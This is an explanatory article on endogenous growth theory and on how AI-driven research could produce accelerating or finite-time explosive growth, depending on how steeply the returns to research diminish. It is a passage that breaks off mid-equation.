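# Endogenous growth models and AI-driven research: when growth explodes in the absence of steep diminishing returns

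## How growth models explain progress by research

Endogenous growth theory explains rising living standards as the result of research and innovation that people and firms choose to pay for. Its modern form dates from the 1980s. Until then, most economists followed Robert Solow's 1956 model, in which technology improved at a rate that nothing else in the economy could influence. Growth of this kind is called "exogenous". In endogenous models, the rate of progress depends on conditions within the economy, including profits, taxes and the number of researchers. Paul Romer, who built the best known of these models, shared the 2018 Nobel memorial prize in economics.

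Endogenous growth models explicitly include the quantity of research, so economists can now also use them to work out what would happen if machines did the research. The results range from a one-off rise in the growth rate to output that becomes infinite at a finite date. Much of the difference depends on how fast the returns to research diminish.

### Output, capital and the growth rate

Output, written Y, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Dividing it by the population L gives output per person, the usual measure of living standards. The simplest models treat everyone as a worker, so L is also the workforce. The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, estimates that American output per person has grown about 2% a year over some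 150 years. Growth at a constant rate is exponential. At 2%, output per person doubles every 35 years and multiplies about twentyfold in 150. Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, contrasts this with arithmetic growth, which adds the same amount each year, so its growth rate falls towards zero.

A production function is an equation that relates output (Y) to inputs, usually labour (L) and capital (K), where capital means machines, buildings and other equipment. Economists generally assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both labour and capital doubles output, since a firm could build an identical second factory. Doubling capital alone raises output by less. In the common form Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3), it raises output by only 26%.

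Capital accumulates when people save part of their output and turn it into equipment. Suppose the economy has one unit of labour, saves 20% of output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. With one unit of capital, output is 1, saving adds 0.2 and wear removes 0.05, so the capital stock grows. At 8 units of capital, output is only 2, so saving adds 0.4, wear removes 0.4, and growth stops. With a saving rate of 40%, growth would stop at about 23 units of capital and an output of 2.8. Solow showed that saving more makes a country richer but cannot keep output per person rising forever.

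Lasting growth therefore needs better technology. The technology level, A, is how much output a given amount of labour and capital yields. Let it multiply labour, so that Y = K^(1/3) · (A·L)^(2/3). If people save a constant share of output, capital ends up growing in step with output, and putting K ∝ Y into the function gives Y ∝ A·L. With suitable units that is simply

Y = A · L.

Capital is implicit and adjusts to technology and labour. Output per person equals the level of technology, A, so it grows at the same rate as technology, g_A.

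### Why ideas differ from machines

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, based his account of A on the nonrivalry of ideas, which means that any number of people can use the same design, formula or piece of software at once without leaving less for anyone else. A machine, by contrast, is a rival good, because while one worker uses it, another cannot.

Romer's example is a maker of computer disk drives that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then produces 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output of storage, the firm can build a second factory and hire another 100 workers, without designing the drive again. If 20,000 hours of engineering would have yielded a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, then a firm that doubled all its inputs, including design time, would produce twice as many drives,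 each with 50% more storage, and so three times the total storage. Production therefore has constant returns to rival inputs such as factories and workers, but increasing returns to rival inputs and ideas together, because output rises by a larger proportion than the inputs do.

Jones explains that one more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive. Output per person, and therefore the standard of living, depends on the amount of capital per person but on the total stock of ideas, because everyone can use the same idea at once.

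Increasing returns also make it hard to explain how research gets funded. Under perfect competition, a firm would pay for each worker and machine at the rate that the last one hired adds to output. Those payments would use up its revenue and leave nothing for the engineers who made the design. Romer's solution was market power. A patent lets the inventor charge more than the cost of production, and the expected profit pays for the research. The protection is only partial, because rivals who can't legally copy a patented product can still learn from reading the patent, which makes their own research more productive.

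### Romer's equation

In Romer's model A is a count of designs. Researchers add to it at a speed proportional both to the research they do and to the number of designs that already exist. Write R for the research input, the total research effort at a moment. Dividing the flow of new designs by the existing stock leaves

g_A = δ · R,

where the constant δ measures how productive research is. Romer's own version has more parts, among them capital goods, human capital and interest rates, but Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows that a toy model with a production function like the one above and this equation keeps its central prediction.

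If 1 million people in a workforce of 100 million do research, and δ is 0.02 per million researchers, technology grows at 2% a year. Moving another million people into research raises that growth rate to 4% permanently. Output initially drops by about 1%, because the number of people making things falls from 99 million to 98 million, but faster growth makes up that loss in roughly six months. After 35 years, output per person has quadrupled, whereas it would have doubled without the move.

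A subsidy that permanently raises the share of people in research thus permanently raises the growth rate, and even a constant population can sustain growth. Economists call a model with these properties fully endogenous. The equation also implies that an economy with twice the people, and the same share of them in research, grows twice as fast, which is known as the scale effect. Romer held that the relevant scale was the stock of human capital, meaning education and skill, and that a large population alone would not produce growth.

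The model's sustained growth depends on the assumption that each researcher's yearly output of designs rises in proportion to A, the number of designs already made. A constant research force then produces constant percentage growth. Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He noted that if past designs raised researchers' output less than proportionally, skilled people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He kept the proportional form because it was convenient and because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. Jones later showed that the assumption is strong enough to keep output per person growing even if knowledge were an ordinary rival good.

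### Jones's objection

Romer's equation has a problem when the number of researchers grows. If that number rises by 1% a year, the predicted growth rate also rises by 1% a year, so 2% growth becomes 4% in 70 years.

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, looked for a rise in growth as research expanded and did not find one. He imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to American output per person since 1880 and extends the line to 1987. The forecast would have been only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987. Meanwhile, the number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, which in Romer's equation should have raised growth from 2% to 10%.

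The growth figures are noisy. Jones's 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. But even a rise of 1.88 points would only have doubled the growth rate, far less than the models predict from a fivefold increase in research. Several other rich countries, including Japan, Germany and Italy, did grow faster after the Second World War than before it, but their growth then slowed again, and Jones attributed the jump to recovery from wartime destruction.

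The early models could still be right if something else held growth back just as research was pushing it up, but Jones thought this would take an astonishing coincidence. Schooling, trade and investment, which various growth models also treat as causes of faster growth, had mostly risen too. The scale effect fits the evidence better over thousands of years, a period in which population and growth rates increased together, as Michael Kremer documented in 1993. But Jones points out that this record fits equally well with a model in which research becomes harder over time, so it does not favor Romer's equation.

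Economists have given two main answers to the objection. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) proposed models in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so steady growth requires an ever larger research force. In models that several economists developed in the late 1990s, a larger population creates more products. The extra researchers work on these additional products, so the research effort per product, and hence the growth rate, stays the same.

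### The general idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that links research to the growth of technology. A more general form than Romer's has room for both obstacles that researchers may meet, the difficulty of further progress and the difficulty of working in large numbers:

g_A = δ · A^(−β) · R^λ.

The exponent β measures how strongly past progress slows further progress. At β = 0, Romer's case, it has no effect. At β = 1, each doubling of the technology level halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces. If a million researchers produced 2% growth a year before the doubling, they produce 1% after it, and returning to 2% takes two million. Models with β above zero are called semi-endogenous, because people still pay for the research but long-run growth requires a growing research input. Many papers write the equation for the number of new ideas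 instead of the percentage growth rate, with an exponent φ on the technology level A. The two forms are equivalent, with φ = 1 − β.

The exponent λ measures the returns to simultaneous research effort. At λ = 1, as in Romer's model, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. Gancia and Zilibotti (2005), in *Horizontal Innovation in the Theory of Growth and Development*, interpret a lower value as duplication, where teams independently make the same discovery. λ may also be lower because researchers have to wait for one another's results. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises a 2% growth rate to 2.8%, and doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers.

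A low λ means that expanding research today speeds up progress less, whatever the technology level, while a high β slows progress later, once research has raised that level.

### When machines supply the research

Whether machines can relieve a shortage of researchers depends on how well they substitute for researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. In their survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) give left and right shoes as an example of perfect complements. Extra left shoes are useless without right ones, so the elasticity is zero. Their example of close substitutes is industrial and handmade goods. When factories made industrial goods plentiful, people spent a larger share of their incomes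 on them.

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below one, they are gross complements, and the scarce input limits output. When it is above one, they are gross substitutes, and the plentiful input can replace the scarce one. The following figures show the difference when the number of human researchers is fixed and the stock of machines grows. They use the standard constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and set the starting level of research to 1.

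| Stock of machines | Research input, elasticity 0.5 | Research input, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding machines can at most double the research input, because people remain the limit, while with an elasticity of 2 there is no ceiling. Growth models represent the step to AI-driven research as a move from the middle column to the right-hand one.

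Research done by people depends on the size of the population and the share of it that works in research. That share cannot pass 100%, and although a richer country can buy more machines, it cannot simply buy more people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later and more technical version of their survey, uses an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second to illustrate how much research capacity machines might provide. If AI software were as capable and as efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Only part of that computing capacity would go to research, but it had doubled about every ten months for six years, faster than any human workforce has ever grown.

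To put machine researchers into the model, Trammell and Korinek suppose that capital becomes a gross substitute for labour in research while the production of goods still needs people. Output then remains proportional to A·L. With a constant saving rate, the capital stock grows roughly in line with output. If a constant share of that capital does research, the research input follows:

R ∝ K ∝ Y ∝ A · L.

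The middle link is only approximately proportional. In an economy that saves 21% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, capital settles at three years' worth of output when growth is 2%. At a steady 16%, it would settle at one year's worth, because the machines were built from earlier output, which was much smaller. As growth accelerates, capital therefore rises less than in proportion to output, though more output still pays for more machines.

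When people do the research, doubling the level of technology does not change the amount of research, R. If machines do it instead, better technology raises output, which is used to buy more machines that do more research. Doubling the technology level then eventually doubles R, even if the population does not grow.

This feedback does not necessarily make growth accelerate. In the long-used "lab-equipment" models that Gancia and Zilibotti describe, firms pay for research with output instead of hiring researchers. In the basic version, a given amount of output always buys the same number of new designs, and earlier designs make research no easier (β = 1 and λ = 1 in the general equation). When A doubles, the economy buys twice as many new designs each year, but the existing stock is also twice as large, so the growth rate stays the same.

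## What "explosive growth" means

If doubling the technology level raises the growth rate, growth accelerates. Economists call some accelerating paths "explosive", but they also use the word for growth that is merely very fast. We can distinguish four paths that an economy growing at 2% a year might take. In each, output Y starts at 1, the population is constant, t is time in years, and g_Y is the growth rate of output at each moment.

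| Path | Growth rate g_Y | Output Y |
|---|---|---|
| One-off rise | 4% from the start | e^(0.04·t) |
| Steadily rising growth rate | 2% + 0.04% · t | e^(0.02·t + 0.0002·t²) |
| Double-exponential growth | 2% · e^(0.02·t) | e^(e^(0.02·t) − 1) |
| Hyperbolic growth | 2% · Y | 1 / (1 − 0.02·t) |

After a one-off rise in the growth rate, output still grows exponentially, only faster. Trammell and Korinek give the example of the Industrial Revolution, which lifted world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. If the growth rate rises steadily, it gains the same amount every year, for example 0.04 percentage points. In double-exponential growth, the rate grows exponentially, for example from 2% to 4% after 35 years and 8% after 70. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with output, for example doubling whenever output doubles.

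The next table gives the growth rate in each year, with the level of output in brackets.

| Year | One-off rise | Steadily rising rate | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2%, then 4% (1) | 2% (1) | 2% (1) | 2% (1) |
| 25 | 4% (2.7) | 3.0% (1.9) | 3.3% (1.9) | 4% (2) |
| 40 | 4% (5.0) | 3.6% (3.1) | 4.5% (3.4) | 10% (5) |
| 49 | 4% (7.1) | 4.0% (4.3) | 5.3% (5.3) | 100% (50) |
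| 50 | 4% (7.4) | 4.0% (4.5) | 5.4% (5.6) | infinite |
| 100 | 4% (55) | 6.0% (55) | 14.8% (595) | no value |

The three accelerating paths start with the same acceleration, and after 25 years their growth rates are still within one percentage point of each other. Jones's confidence interval for the change in American growth was more than three percentage points wide, so an economist in year 25 would have trouble telling which path the economy was on.

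The paths separate because the growth rate responds differently to the level of output on each. Once output has grown a thousandfold, the growth rate is about 8% on the path where it rises steadily, 16% on the double-exponential path and 2,000% on the hyperbolic path. On the hyperbolic path, the first three doublings of output take 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years, and the tenth takes 18 days. Infinitely many doublings take 50 years in total. On the double-exponential path, the first three doublings take 26, 17 and 13 years, and the tenth takes four and a half years. These times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so output never becomes infinite.

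Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, turns this into a general test, which is to add up the time each small gain takes as the quantity grows to infinity. If the total is finite, the equation has a singularity, a date at which its solution becomes infinite. Ord finds that a quantity A that increases at a speed of A · log(A) grows double-exponentially, with no singularity, but that a speed of A · (log(A))² produces one. He also warns that a rising growth rate doesn't by itself imply a singularity. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next, and kept to that pattern, it would still be finite at every date.

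### Type I and Type II explosions

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) divides growth explosions into two types. In a Type I explosion, growth rates increase without bound but are finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Double-exponential growth is Type I, as is growth whose rate rises steadily forever, while hyperbolic growth is Type II. A one-off rise in the growth rate, however large, is neither type.

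Writers who predict a "singularity" do not all mean the same type. Aghion and colleagues interpret the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as predicting Type I. Kurzweil puts his singularity around 2045. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred equations without a mathematical singularity because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

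The first example that Aghion and colleagues give is an economy in which machines can do every task in the production of goods. Output is then

Y = A · K,

where A is now the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. Labour no longer holds production back. If people save a share s of output, saving adds s·Y to the capital stock each year, which is a proportion s·A of the stock. Suppose technology improves at a constant rate g. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so

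g_Y = g + s · A.

This leaves out depreciation, which subtracts a constant from the growth rate. With a saving rate of 21%, depreciation of 5% a year, technology growth of 2% a year and a starting value of one third for A, output at first grows at 2 + 21/3 − 5 = 4% a year. A doubles every 35 years, so growth rises to 11% after 35 years, 25% after 70 and 53% after 105.

Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If that number is constant, the machines multiply exponentially, and automation changes the growth rate only once. If it rises, the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. People might respond by saving less, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how readily people postpone spending, the saving rate cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

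The explosion is still only Type I, because the 2% improvement in technology is an assumption and extra output does not speed it up. A is finite at every date, so the growth rate is too. In Aghion and colleagues' second example, machines also do the research and more output leads to faster technological progress, which produces a Type II explosion.

### The date of the infinity

The simplest equation with this feedback is

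dA/dt = g0 · A^(1+ε),

where A is again the technology level, starting at 1, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g_A = g0 · A^ε. So g0 is the initial growth rate, and ε measures the strength of the feedback. At ε = 1, doubling the technology level doubles the growth rate, while at ε = 0.1 it raises the growth rate by only 7%. In the general idea production function, if the research input rises in proportion to A, ε equals λ − β.

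To solve the equation, put everything that involves A on one side:

A^(−1−ε) dA = g0 dt.

Integrating from the starting level of 1 up to A gives

(1 − A^(−ε)) / ε = g0 · t.

The left side tells how long the climb takes. If ε is positive, A^(−ε) shrinks towards zero as A rises, so the left side never exceeds 1/ε, and A passes every finite level before

t = 1 / (ε · g0).

Solving for A shows the whole path:

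A = (1 − ε · g0 · t)^(−1/ε).

With initial growth of 2%, the model reaches infinity after 50 years if ε = 1 and after 500 years if ε = 0.1. Weaker feedback, meaning a smaller positive ε, delays the infinity but doesn't prevent it. If ε = 0, growth is exponential, and if ε is negative, the growth rate falls over time.

The growth rate along the path is 1/(ε × years remaining). At ε = 1, growth is 10% a year when ten years remain and 100% when one year remains, whatever the initial rate.

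### How to read a mathematical infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over two millennia. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had an error of five and a half years either way.

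*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) compares the formula with actual population growth. In 1960, population was doubling about every 30 years. Under the formula, it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula matched the actual population until the 1990s but not afterward.

It failed because rising incomes stopped producing larger families and richer people had fewer children. This broke a feedback loop that Davidson (2021) describes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, in which more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson also reports a similar curve for world output since 10,000 BCE, which reaches infinity by 2047.

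If a growth model reaches infinity at a finite date, at least one of its assumptions must fail before then. We cannot infer from the infinity which assumption will fail, how early, or how high the growth rate will get first. The population formula matched world population well for three decades after its publication, but growth slowed and never came near the rates the formula implied for the 2010s.

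Economists who use such models do not expect the predicted infinity to occur. Trammell and Korinek note that physics rules out both that infinity and endless exponential growth. They say the relevant possibility is growth that resembles the model for some time, until land, energy or something else runs short. Ord adds that the growing quantity can increase enormously even during a short period on a hyperbolic path.

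In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the model in this limited way for AI software. They assume that AI does all AI research and that ε is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. With the same figures, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate that the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. Chan and colleagues reject the infinity because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. But their tenfold acceleration comes nine-tenths of the way through those 19 months, and it requires ε to stay at 0.39 through more than eight doublings.

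The equation also assumes that every improvement speeds up the next one immediately. If the growth rate on the hyperbolic path instead adjusts only once a year, to 2% times output at the start of that year, output in year 50 is about 18 instead of infinite. It reaches about 7,000 in year 56 and keeps rising very fast, but it is finite in every year. In the model that Li and colleagues use, any fixed delay in the feedback turns hyperbolic growth into double-exponential growth. Ord shows that a singularity requires the time for one round of feedback to shrink towards zero quickly enough. He considers this highly unlikely, so he thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely to take the form of acceleration without a singularity.

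### Growth of 30% a year

Many forecasts use "explosive" in a looser sense that does not require output to reach infinity. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. At 30%, output doubles in less than three years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same threshold but measures growth against the highest output of any earlier year, so a recovery from a crash does not count.

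By this definition, even a one-off rise in the growth rate can be explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an economy in which technology stands still but people can build AI workers as well as other capital. They estimate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the computing hardware to match one human worker would cost about $15,000. Output would then grow by 30% a year with a saving rate of about 20%. The growth rate would be constant, so this is neither a Type I nor a Type II explosion.

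Conversely, even if an equation has a singularity, output may have to increase by an implausibly large factor before growth reaches 30%. The following figures come from the solution above, assuming that output is proportional to technology and initially grows at 2%.

| ε | Years until infinity | Years until growth reaches 30% | Increase in output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 23 | 4-fold |
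| 1 | 50 | 47 | 15-fold |
| 0.5 | 100 | 93 | 225-fold |
| 0.1 | 500 | 467 | 577-billion-fold |

At ε = 1, the economy needs to become only 15 times larger for growth to reach 30% a year. At ε = 0.1, the model is still hyperbolic, but some physical limit would almost certainly stop the acceleration long before growth reached that rate.

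## Two kinds of diminishing returns to research, and when they are steep

The feedback strength ε equals λ − β when the research input rises in proportion to technology, so two different obstacles can produce the same ε. Returns to research can fall over time as new ideas get harder to find, which Ord and others call "fishing out" (a positive β). They can also fall at a given moment as more people or machines do research at once, which is called "stepping on toes" (a λ below 1).

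A temporary burst of research shows the difference. Suppose a country doubles its research for one year and then goes back to the old level. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0, technology grows by 2.8% that year instead of 2%, and growth then returns to 2%. The crowding ends with the burst, and technology permanently stays about 0.8% ahead of where it would have been. If β is positive, the burst also uses up some of the easier discoveries, so later research yields slightly less than it otherwise would and the lead gradually shrinks towards zero.

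### Crowded research and harder research

Suppose ten teams work on the same problem, and each has an independent 20% chance of solving it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Ten times the effort therefore yields only 4.5 times the expected progress, so λ is below 1. Another ninety teams could add at most 11 percentage points. The example does not determine β, because the next problem may be no harder than this one.

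An experiment that takes a year has a similar effect if each experiment depends on the result of the last. No number of researchers can then complete more than one round a year, although the hundredth round may teach as much as the first. Extra researchers can still help by testing several versions at once. Suppose a laboratory tests R versions of a process each year and keeps the best, and each version is equally likely to improve technology by any amount from 0 to 4%. The best version's expected improvement is

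4% · R / (R + 1).

One version gives 2%, nine give 3.6% and 99 give 3.96%. No number of versions gives more than 4%, because no such improvement exists.

If larger improvements exist but are rare, there is no such limit. Suppose improvements average 2% and follow an exponential distribution, so each further percentage point of improvement is rarer by the same factor. The best of ten versions then improves technology by about 6%, the best of a hundred by 10% and the best of a thousand by 15%. Each tenfold increase in research adds roughly the same amount to growth, so growth rises with the logarithm of research.

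β captures the diminishing returns in a field whose easy discoveries are gone. A small team finds less than a team of the same size did fifty years earlier, even if nobody duplicates its work. Doubling the number of researchers might still double the rate of discovery, but from a lower starting rate.

Long records of steady growth let us estimate only the ratio of β to λ, not each value separately. If research grows at a constant rate n and technology at a constant rate g, the extra research must offset the extra difficulty, which requires λ·n = β·g. If research grows at 4% a year and technology at 2%, β must be twice λ, but λ could be 1 or 0.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, gives an estimate of β = 3.1 assuming λ = 1, which falls to 2.4 if λ is 3/4.

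Trammell and Korinek point out that such estimates cannot show whether both numbers are very low or very high. They interpret some fully endogenous theories as effectively setting both to zero. The difference matters little for explaining the past century, but it matters a great deal if machines suddenly multiply research effort by a hundred. Growth of 2% would rise to 200% with λ = 1, but only to 3.2% with λ = 0.1.

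### From a power to a ceiling

To study crowding alone, we can set β to zero and replace R^λ with a function f that rises with research but can have any shape:

g_A = f(R).

Suppose machines do the research while the production of goods still needs people, so R rises roughly in proportion to A. Both start at 1 in the units used here. The table compares five versions of f, each giving 2% growth at the start. The logarithm is 2% · (1 + ln R), the log of a log is 2% · (1 + ln(1 + ln R)), and the ceiling is the formula for the laboratory above.

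| Research input R | Power, λ = 0.5 | Power, λ = 0.1 | Logarithm | Log of a log | Ceiling of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 6.6% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 3.2% | 11% | 5.4% | 3.96% |
| 10,000 | 200% | 5.0% | 20% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000% | 8.0% | 30% | 7.4% | 4.0% |

If growth depends on R through the power R^λ, setting R = A gives dA/dt = 2% · A^(1+λ), which is the hyperbolic equation with ε = λ. A reaches infinity after 50/λ years, so even a λ as small as 0.01 only delays this until year 5,000.

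The remaining cases are easier to solve with x = ln A, the natural logarithm of the technology level. The growth rate of A is the speed at which x rises, so

dx/dt = f(e^x).

If f is the logarithm, this becomes dx/dt = 2% · (1 + x). The quantity 1 + x rises at a speed proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially, and

A = e^(e^(0.02·t) − 1).

This is the double-exponential path from the earlier tables.

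If f is a log of a log, dx/dt = 2% · (1 + ln(1 + x)), and the growth rate rises slowly, reaching 4% after 56 years, 6% after 148 and 8% after 326. The rate has no upper limit, but each further percentage point takes longer than the last.

With the ceiling, growth rises to 3% after 44 years and 3.6% after 77, and approaches 4% without reaching it. In the long run, technology grows exponentially. Automating research therefore raises the growth rate only once, over several decades.

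### The test for steep returns

Ord's test for a singularity covers all these cases. Each small step in x takes a time of dx / f(e^x), so the total time until technology becomes infinite is

T = ∫ dx / f(e^x), from x = 0 to infinity.

The model has a finite-time explosion if the integral converges to a finite value; otherwise, technology is finite at every date. Mathematicians call this Osgood's test, and both *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) and *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) state it as a necessary and sufficient condition.

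Diminishing returns are steep when the integral diverges. For a power of R, the integral is 50 · ∫ e^(−λx) dx = 50/λ, which is finite, so the returns are not steep. For the logarithm, it is 50 · ∫ dx/(1 + x) = 50 · ln(1 + x), which grows without bound, so the returns are steep. With a log of a log or a ceiling, each step at high x takes even longer than with the logarithm, so the integral also diverges.

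Growth can eventually rise more slowly than every positive power of R and still become infinite in finite time. If growth is 2% · (1 + ln R)², for example, the integral is 50 · ∫ dx/(1 + x)² = 50, so the model reaches infinity in year 50, just as it does with λ = 1. The boundary therefore lies between the logarithm and its square. Ord describes an endless family of functions in this gap. Multiplying the logarithm by a log of a log gives triple-exponential growth, and another factor of the same kind gives quadruple-exponential growth. Neither reaches infinity in finite time, but raising the last factor to any power above one makes the model do so again.

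Ord argues that the real economy seems unlikely to fall in such a narrow gap mainly because economists assume a power function and then ask which exponent is right. If the shape of the function is unknown, a logarithm deserves some probability too.

The result doesn't depend on research rising exactly in proportion to technology. If R instead rises with the square or the square root of A, e^x in the integral becomes e^(2x) or e^(x/2). That changes when technology becomes infinite, but not whether it does.

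But the test considers only how f behaves as research grows without limit, so it can be a poor guide to the next few centuries. In the table, the logarithm gives faster growth than the power with λ = 0.1 in every row after the first, and it stays ahead until research has grown about five-quadrillion-fold. An economy with logarithmic returns reaches 30% growth after 135 years, when output is 1.2 million times its starting level. With λ = 0.1, reaching the same growth rate takes 467 years and a 577-billion-fold increase in output. Explosive growth in the looser sense of 30% a year is therefore possible in this model even when diminishing returns are steep enough to rule out infinite output in finite time.

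### Young's research function

The log of a log comes from a published growth model. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, assumes that a firm must invest labour one period in advance to sell a product. Let q be the quality of the new version divided by the best quality so far. The investment takes

F = c · e^(μ·q)

workers, where c and μ are constants. Even a firm that leaves quality unchanged (q = 1) must pay c · e^μ, which Young treats as a fixed cost of production. Only the labour above that amount is research.

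Suppose c is 10 and e^μ is also 10. The firm then needs 100 workers to sell the product at its old quality, 1,000 to double the quality, 10,000 to triple it and 100,000 to quadruple it. Each tenfold increase in workers buys the same absolute improvement. Solving the equation for q gives q = ln(F/c) / μ, and the growth rate of quality over the period is

ln q = ln(ln(F/c)) − ln μ.

The inner logarithm arises because the number of workers needed rises exponentially with the size of the quality improvement, and the outer one converts a ratio of qualities into a growth rate. If a period lasted 35 years, growth would be 2.0% a year with 1,000 workers, 3.1% with 10,000, 4.0% with 100,000 and 4.6% with a million.

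The labour needed to improve a product depends only on the ratio q, so doubling quality takes the same labour whether the product is primitive or advanced. This means β = 0, and all the diminishing returns in this function come from doing more research at once. The exponential form is an assumption in what Young presents as a simple model. The assumption matters for all "second-wave" models, in which a larger population develops more products, because *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) finds that without severely diminishing returns these models imply huge gains from having fewer products. The paper calls such returns "empirically questionable".

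### Lashkari's cap

Young's function has no upper limit, but growth rises so slowly that Trammell and Korinek treat it, very roughly, as having a ceiling. They mention it alongside a model by the economist Danial Lashkari with an exact ceiling.

In Lashkari's (2018) version, from *Innovation, Knowledge Diffusion, and Selection*, a firm chooses the rate γ at which its productivity will grow. For each production worker, it must employ φ(γ) workers on innovation. The function φ starts at zero, rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a maximum rate, so each further gain in growth takes more research than the last, and no finite amount of research is enough to reach the maximum. For the laboratory with the 4% ceiling, the equivalent research requirement is γ / (4% − γ), so growth of 2% takes one unit of research, 3% takes three units and 3.6% takes nine.

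The costs in Lashkari's model rise with the number of production workers because those workers have to help test new methods or train in them. A firm that doubles both its production staff and its research staff therefore grows no faster. This form of crowding applies well below the cap.

The cap is weak evidence about the real economy. Lashkari (2019), in slides for the same paper, fits the model to American firms using an ordinary power function for the cost, which makes the cost finite at the maximum rate. That rate is also where a condition from the 2018 draft that keeps the firm's choice well behaved would fail. In the slides, the cap makes the model solvable; it does not measure how fast research can go. The paper's subject is also different. Its later draft, *Innovation Policy in Theories of Knowledge Diffusion and Selection* (2023), is about how taxes and subsidies should direct innovation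 among firms.

### Automation under a ceiling

Suppose nonetheless that a ceiling of 4% exists and that technology now grows at 2%. With a constant population and only human researchers, that rate continues. If machines take over research, the research input rises and growth approaches 4%. A sudden hundredfold increase in research would raise growth to 3.96% almost at once, and the next hundredfold increase would add less than 0.04 percentage points. With a growing population of human researchers, growth would approach the same ceiling without machines, as Trammell and Korinek note, and automation would change only how soon it got there.

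The benefit therefore depends on how far below the ceiling the economy is today, and there is historical reason to doubt that the distance is large. Jones recorded a fivefold increase in American research with no clear rise in growth. Under the 4% formula, if growth was 2% at the end of that period, it should have been only 0.7% at the beginning. If growth had instead risen from 1.8% to 2.0%, a formula of the same shape would put the ceiling at 2.06%, and unlimited machine research would add almost nothing. The growth figures are too noisy to rule out a higher ceiling. The calculation also assumes that a larger research force works on the same products. If it spreads over more products, as in Young's model, research on each one may not have increased, and each could still be far below its ceiling.

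Automating the production of goods as well changes the outcome much more. Output is then Y = A·K, as in Aghion and colleagues' first example. The ceiling limits how fast A grows, but the growth rate of output rises with the level of A. The table compares the earlier figures for that economy, where technology grows at 2%, with the figures for growth at the ceiling.

| Year | Output growth, technology growing at 2% | Output growth, technology growing at 4% |
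|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 6% |
| 35 | 11% | 27% |
| 70 | 25% | 111% |
| 105 | 53% | 447% |

Output grows double-exponentially in both columns and is finite at every date. At the ceiling, output growth passes 30% a year after about 37 years instead of 78. Output can therefore eventually more than double every year even if technology growth is limited to 4% a year.

Full automation also makes the test for steep returns stricter. When only research is automated, machines become more plentiful roughly in step with technology. When machines also produce goods, they multiply exponentially even if technology stands still, so the logarithm of their number rises steadily, and faster as technology improves. With f(K) = 2% · (1 + ln K) and K starting at 1, the model is

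g_A = 2% · (1 + ln K) and g_K = 7% · A − 5%,

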